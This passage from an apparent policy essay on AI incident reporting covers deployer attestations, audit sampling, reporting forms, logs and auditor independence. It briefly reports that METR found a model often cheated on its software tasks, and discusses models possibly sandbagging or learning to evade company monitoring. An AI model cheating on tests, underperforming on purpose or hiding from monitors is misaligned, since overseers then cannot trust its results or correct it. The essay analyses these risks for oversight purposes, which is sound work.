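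The rule assumes that auditors recognise every false report they check. If they catch only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. They should catch nearly all wrong dates and version numbers, but they may agree with a deployer's mistaken guess about what would have happened without the AI. A clean audit also provides no evidence about incidents that nobody reported. Even if only 1% of 10,000 reports are false, those 100 could include the worst cases, so a regulator should check every report of a death and sample the rest.

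The company must not be able to influence which of its claims are audited. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes a lottery for checking important research claims, so that a laboratory can't steer checkers away from its weaker ones. The expected penalty for making something up rises with the chance of selection, and audits would affect an employer's decision about whether to disclose AI's role in a layoff in the same way.

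### Five uses, from safest to riskiest

The same attestation can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. The table starts with the use that attestations support best.

| Use | What it needs from the reports |
|---|---|
| Early warning | At least one correct report of each new problem |
| Counting incidents | Error rates that are known and don't change |
| Comparing companies | Similar error rates at every company |
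| Setting thresholds | Accuracy close to the threshold |
| Clearing a system of blame | Very few missed causes |

Early warning can work even when most deployers don't report the harm. If the same fault harms patients at ten hospitals, and each has a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 99.9%. If each has only a 10% chance, it's 65%. But this assumes that the hospitals judge independently. If they all blame the patients' illnesses, the regulator could receive no reports.

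Regulators can reduce that risk by taking reports from more kinds of people and by including near misses, events that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews nine safety-critical industries and cites an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. It also describes a study of aircraft hitting wildlife, in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7%. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

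Counting is harder. In the example, deployers blamed AI for 95 incidents and it had caused 100, but the totals are close only because the missed cases and false alarms nearly cancel out. If AI's true share doubled to 200, the count would rise to only 140. If its true share stayed the same and deployers became more willing to admit it, at 70% instead of 50%, the count would rise to 115. A regulator who knows the error rates from audits can correct for them:

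true share = (reported share − false-blame rate) / (admission rate − false-blame rate)

With the original figures this is (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.5 − 0.05), or 10%, which is correct. The regulator has to repeat the audits regularly, because a scandal or a new law could change how willing companies are to admit things.

Comparing companies by the number of incidents they report can easily make a company with more incidents look safer. A company that has 40 incidents and reports 80% of them will report 32, while one that has 80 and reports 30% will report 24. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had told it about incidents of model misbehaviour inside the company, and METR found this reassuring about OpenAI's ability to catch serious problems. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Ranking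 companies by disclosed incidents would give OpenAI a reason to stop disclosing them.

Thresholds require accurate estimates where accuracy is hardest to achieve. If a company's estimates of AI's effect on its research can be 30% too low, it has to act when the estimate reaches 1.4 to be sure of acting by the time the true figure is 2. A regulator can still make some use of the company's judgment by accepting its word that it has crossed a threshold, but asking for outside evidence when it says it hasn't. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report supports this caution, because it found that Anthropic had not adequately justified its conclusion that the risk was very low.

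Clearing a system of blame is the riskiest use of a deployer's attestation because it depends entirely on a denial. For a denial to lower the probability that AI played a role from 10% to below 1%, the deployer would have to admit AI's role in more than 91% of the cases where it had one. In the latest federal study, US hospitals failed to capture about half of the harm to their patients, and that failure comes before any decision about what to admit. An insurer or regulator that wants to clear a system therefore needs an investigation with access to the records.

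### OpenAI's answers to METR

Company statements are more useful alongside tests. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it could measure what the model did but had less insight into whether OpenAI's methods made the results misleading. So it asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist". The answers increased its confidence in its measurements of the model's abilities and in its monitoring, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR also had an AI system review GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose.

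It makes sense to use both tests and the company's own statements. Tests catch some things the company doesn't know or wouldn't admit, and the company can answer questions that tests can't. For example, a model's written reasoning is better evidence if the company hasn't trained the model to make that reasoning look innocent, and the company knows whether it has.

But outsiders can't tell how strong OpenAI's answers were as evidence. On the forum LessWrong, Sato replied to questions about the evaluation and wrote that METR had redacted details and specific language about the checklist, but that none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions. By Bayes' rule, the answers should raise METR's confidence only to the extent that OpenAI would have answered differently if there had been a problem. A problem would be more likely to change the answer to a precise question put to the engineers who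 trained the model than the answer to a general request for reassurance, but readers don't know which kind METR asked.

For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI updated its answers to a later questionnaire, and METR ended up relying more on OpenAI's information because its own main test didn't work well. The test estimates how long a software task must take a skilled person before the model fails at it half the time. The model often cheated, so the estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered neither figure robust. It concluded that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI abilities.

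METR disclosed that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information, though METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to OpenAI's review. METR also warned that this kind of evaluation can't establish whether models are learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

### Asking for facts before causes

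Deployers know some things much better than others, and a good reporting form would start with those. The current international model partly does the reverse. In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) set out 29 items for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), seven of them mandatory. For one mandatory item, the person reporting must say how the AI system relates to the incident, choosing from options such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error". The options include "other" but not "unknown". The system's name and version are optional, so a hospital could complete the form by giving its opinion of the cause without identifying the software.

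The OECD did this because it wants anyone to be able to report, and a patient's family may not know which version a hospital used. Countries can make more items mandatory, and they should do so for deployers, who can look up the version in a few minutes.

The framework is becoming an international standard. According to Garris, in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, the working draft has 36 items and a target date of October 2027. The standard won't determine who must report, or when, so two countries could use the same form and still collect very different incidents.

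Sidhu and colleagues propose that reporters first give what they can reasonably know, including suspected causes, and mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown. A full analysis of the cause could follow. This order suits AI because, as Carnegie Mellon University (2026) notes, underlying causes are hard to work out from a system's observable characteristics.

In the case of the woman who died of a torn artery after a triage tool ranked her low, the hospital's first report could give the tool's version, its ranking, her blood pressure, and the times she arrived and died. The hospital could then estimate a 20% chance that the tool caused her death and name the main rival explanation, that she would have died even with prompt treatment. An investigator would know to ask a heart surgeon how likely that is.

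Percentages also preserve information that a yes-or-no answer loses. A regulator can add up 100 estimates of 20% and expect that the tool caused about 20 of the deaths, but would count none from 100 correct answers of "not the probable cause." Auditors can also check the percentages. If they conclude the tool caused about 40 of those deaths, the hospitals' estimates are too low.

### Keeping evidence of what would have happened

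Deployers can also record evidence of what would have happened without the system before anything goes wrong. In the triage case, the hospital had to guess whether the nurse would have ranked the woman higher without the tool. If nurses entered their own ranking before seeing the tool's, the hospital could look up the answer. This would take extra time, so the hospital might do it only for a random sample of patients. Nurses might also take less care over a ranking they expect the tool to replace.

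A deployer can measure time savings and other common outcomes by holding back a comparison group. Suppose a help desk handles 2,000 requests a month and randomly assigns 10% of them to staff working without AI. If handling times have a standard deviation of 10 minutes, the company can estimate the average time saved to within about 1.5 minutes. It should start early, since METR's second trial showed how reluctant people become to work without AI. This method is much less useful for rare accidents, because the comparison group would have to be enormous, and withholding the system may be unethical if it is known to prevent harm.

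Logs help investigators examine single incidents. Sidhu and colleagues recommend recording the system's inputs, outputs, version and settings, and storing them so that any later change is detectable. With these records, an investigator may be able to rerun the incident. Detailed logs about patients or customers can threaten their privacy, so a deployer should restrict access and delete records it no longer needs. A rule could require the deployer to keep the full record for a fixed period that gives people time to complain.

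### Who checks the company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for the companies that develop the most advanced AI. It describes the cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the audit depends on | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests, but largely the company's own statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
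| 2 | Months | Mostly direct evidence, assuming no active deception | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | Access to all the company's activities | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Checks designed to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for all such companies and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Level 3 would be very difficult today, and they consider level 4 infeasible. Today's practical audits are therefore much better at catching carelessness than lies, and a reader who sees only that a company has "passed an audit" could easily overestimate what the audit would have caught.

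Brundage and colleagues also want payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Paying the same fee whatever the auditor finds isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope for repeat business. The Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors is good evidence for this concern.

Even METR depends on companies' cooperation, although its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* states that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations. In early 2026 it assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that the need for good relationships affected some of METR's decisions. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

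Companies could also leave that exercise at any point before they approved the use of their non-public information, and METR would not tell anyone. Such a rule can distort any voluntary assessment. If five companies take part and the one with the worst safeguards leaves, the published report will make the industry look safer than it is, even if every sentence about the other four is true. Publishing the list of participants at the start would prevent this, although fewer companies might then agree to join.

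### Cost, secrecy and fear of reporting

Few deployers could afford a million-dollar audit, and most don't need one, because checking a hospital's report against its logs is far simpler than auditing a leading AI company. A regulator can also spread the cost, because 300 random audits give about the same 1% limit whether there are 3,000 reports or 300,000. If each audit cost $2,000, the sample would cost $600,000. But that limit would apply to the reports as a whole, and getting the same limit for each of ten companies would take 3,000 audits.

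The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for leading AI developers, argues that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety processes but can't replace them. This is right, since auditors see a sample and the company can monitor everything. That dependence on internal processes is a good reason for auditors to check them as well as individual reports.

Confidentiality is a more serious problem. Some details of AI systems would help competitors or attackers, and logs may contain private information. Brundage and colleagues suggest having auditors work at the company or on monitored devices, and giving full audit reports to boards and sometimes to regulators while the public gets a summary. The public then has to trust the auditor instead of the company. The summary could at least state how many of the company's reports the auditors checked, how they chose them,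 and how many conflicted with the records, none of which would reveal a trade secret. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions.

More checking could also discourage people from reporting. Wei and Heim explain that a system meant to help an industry learn from mistakes often needs different rules from one meant to hold companies responsible. US aviation separates the two. NASA runs a confidential system for reporting safety problems on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator can't use the reports to punish people, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

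Copying the aviation model may not be enough. The US railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that the model would transfer easily to AI, where competition makes companies reluctant to share information and there are almost no unions to help run such schemes. Confidential reports from individual staff may be more realistic than voluntary reports from companies, since a nurse or an engineer can report a problem that their employer would prefer to keep quiet. Full anonymity protects staff better, but it makes follow-up questions difficult or impossible.

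Companies have a related worry about mandatory reports. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) warns against rules under which sharing safety information accidentally triggers a duty to report, and against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. A two-stage report addresses the deadline problem, because a company can send the facts within days and take longer to analyze the cause. Preventing accidental reporting duties requires a clear legal rule that warning a competitor about a flaw doesn't count as admitting to an incident.

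Penalties should follow the same division between facts and opinions. If a hospital sends complete records but honestly and wrongly blames the patient's artery, investigators have what they need to correct the error, and a fine would mainly teach other hospitals to write less. Deleting the tool's ranking should bring a heavy fine even if the tool turns out to be blameless, because the deletion makes a mistaken judgment much harder to find.
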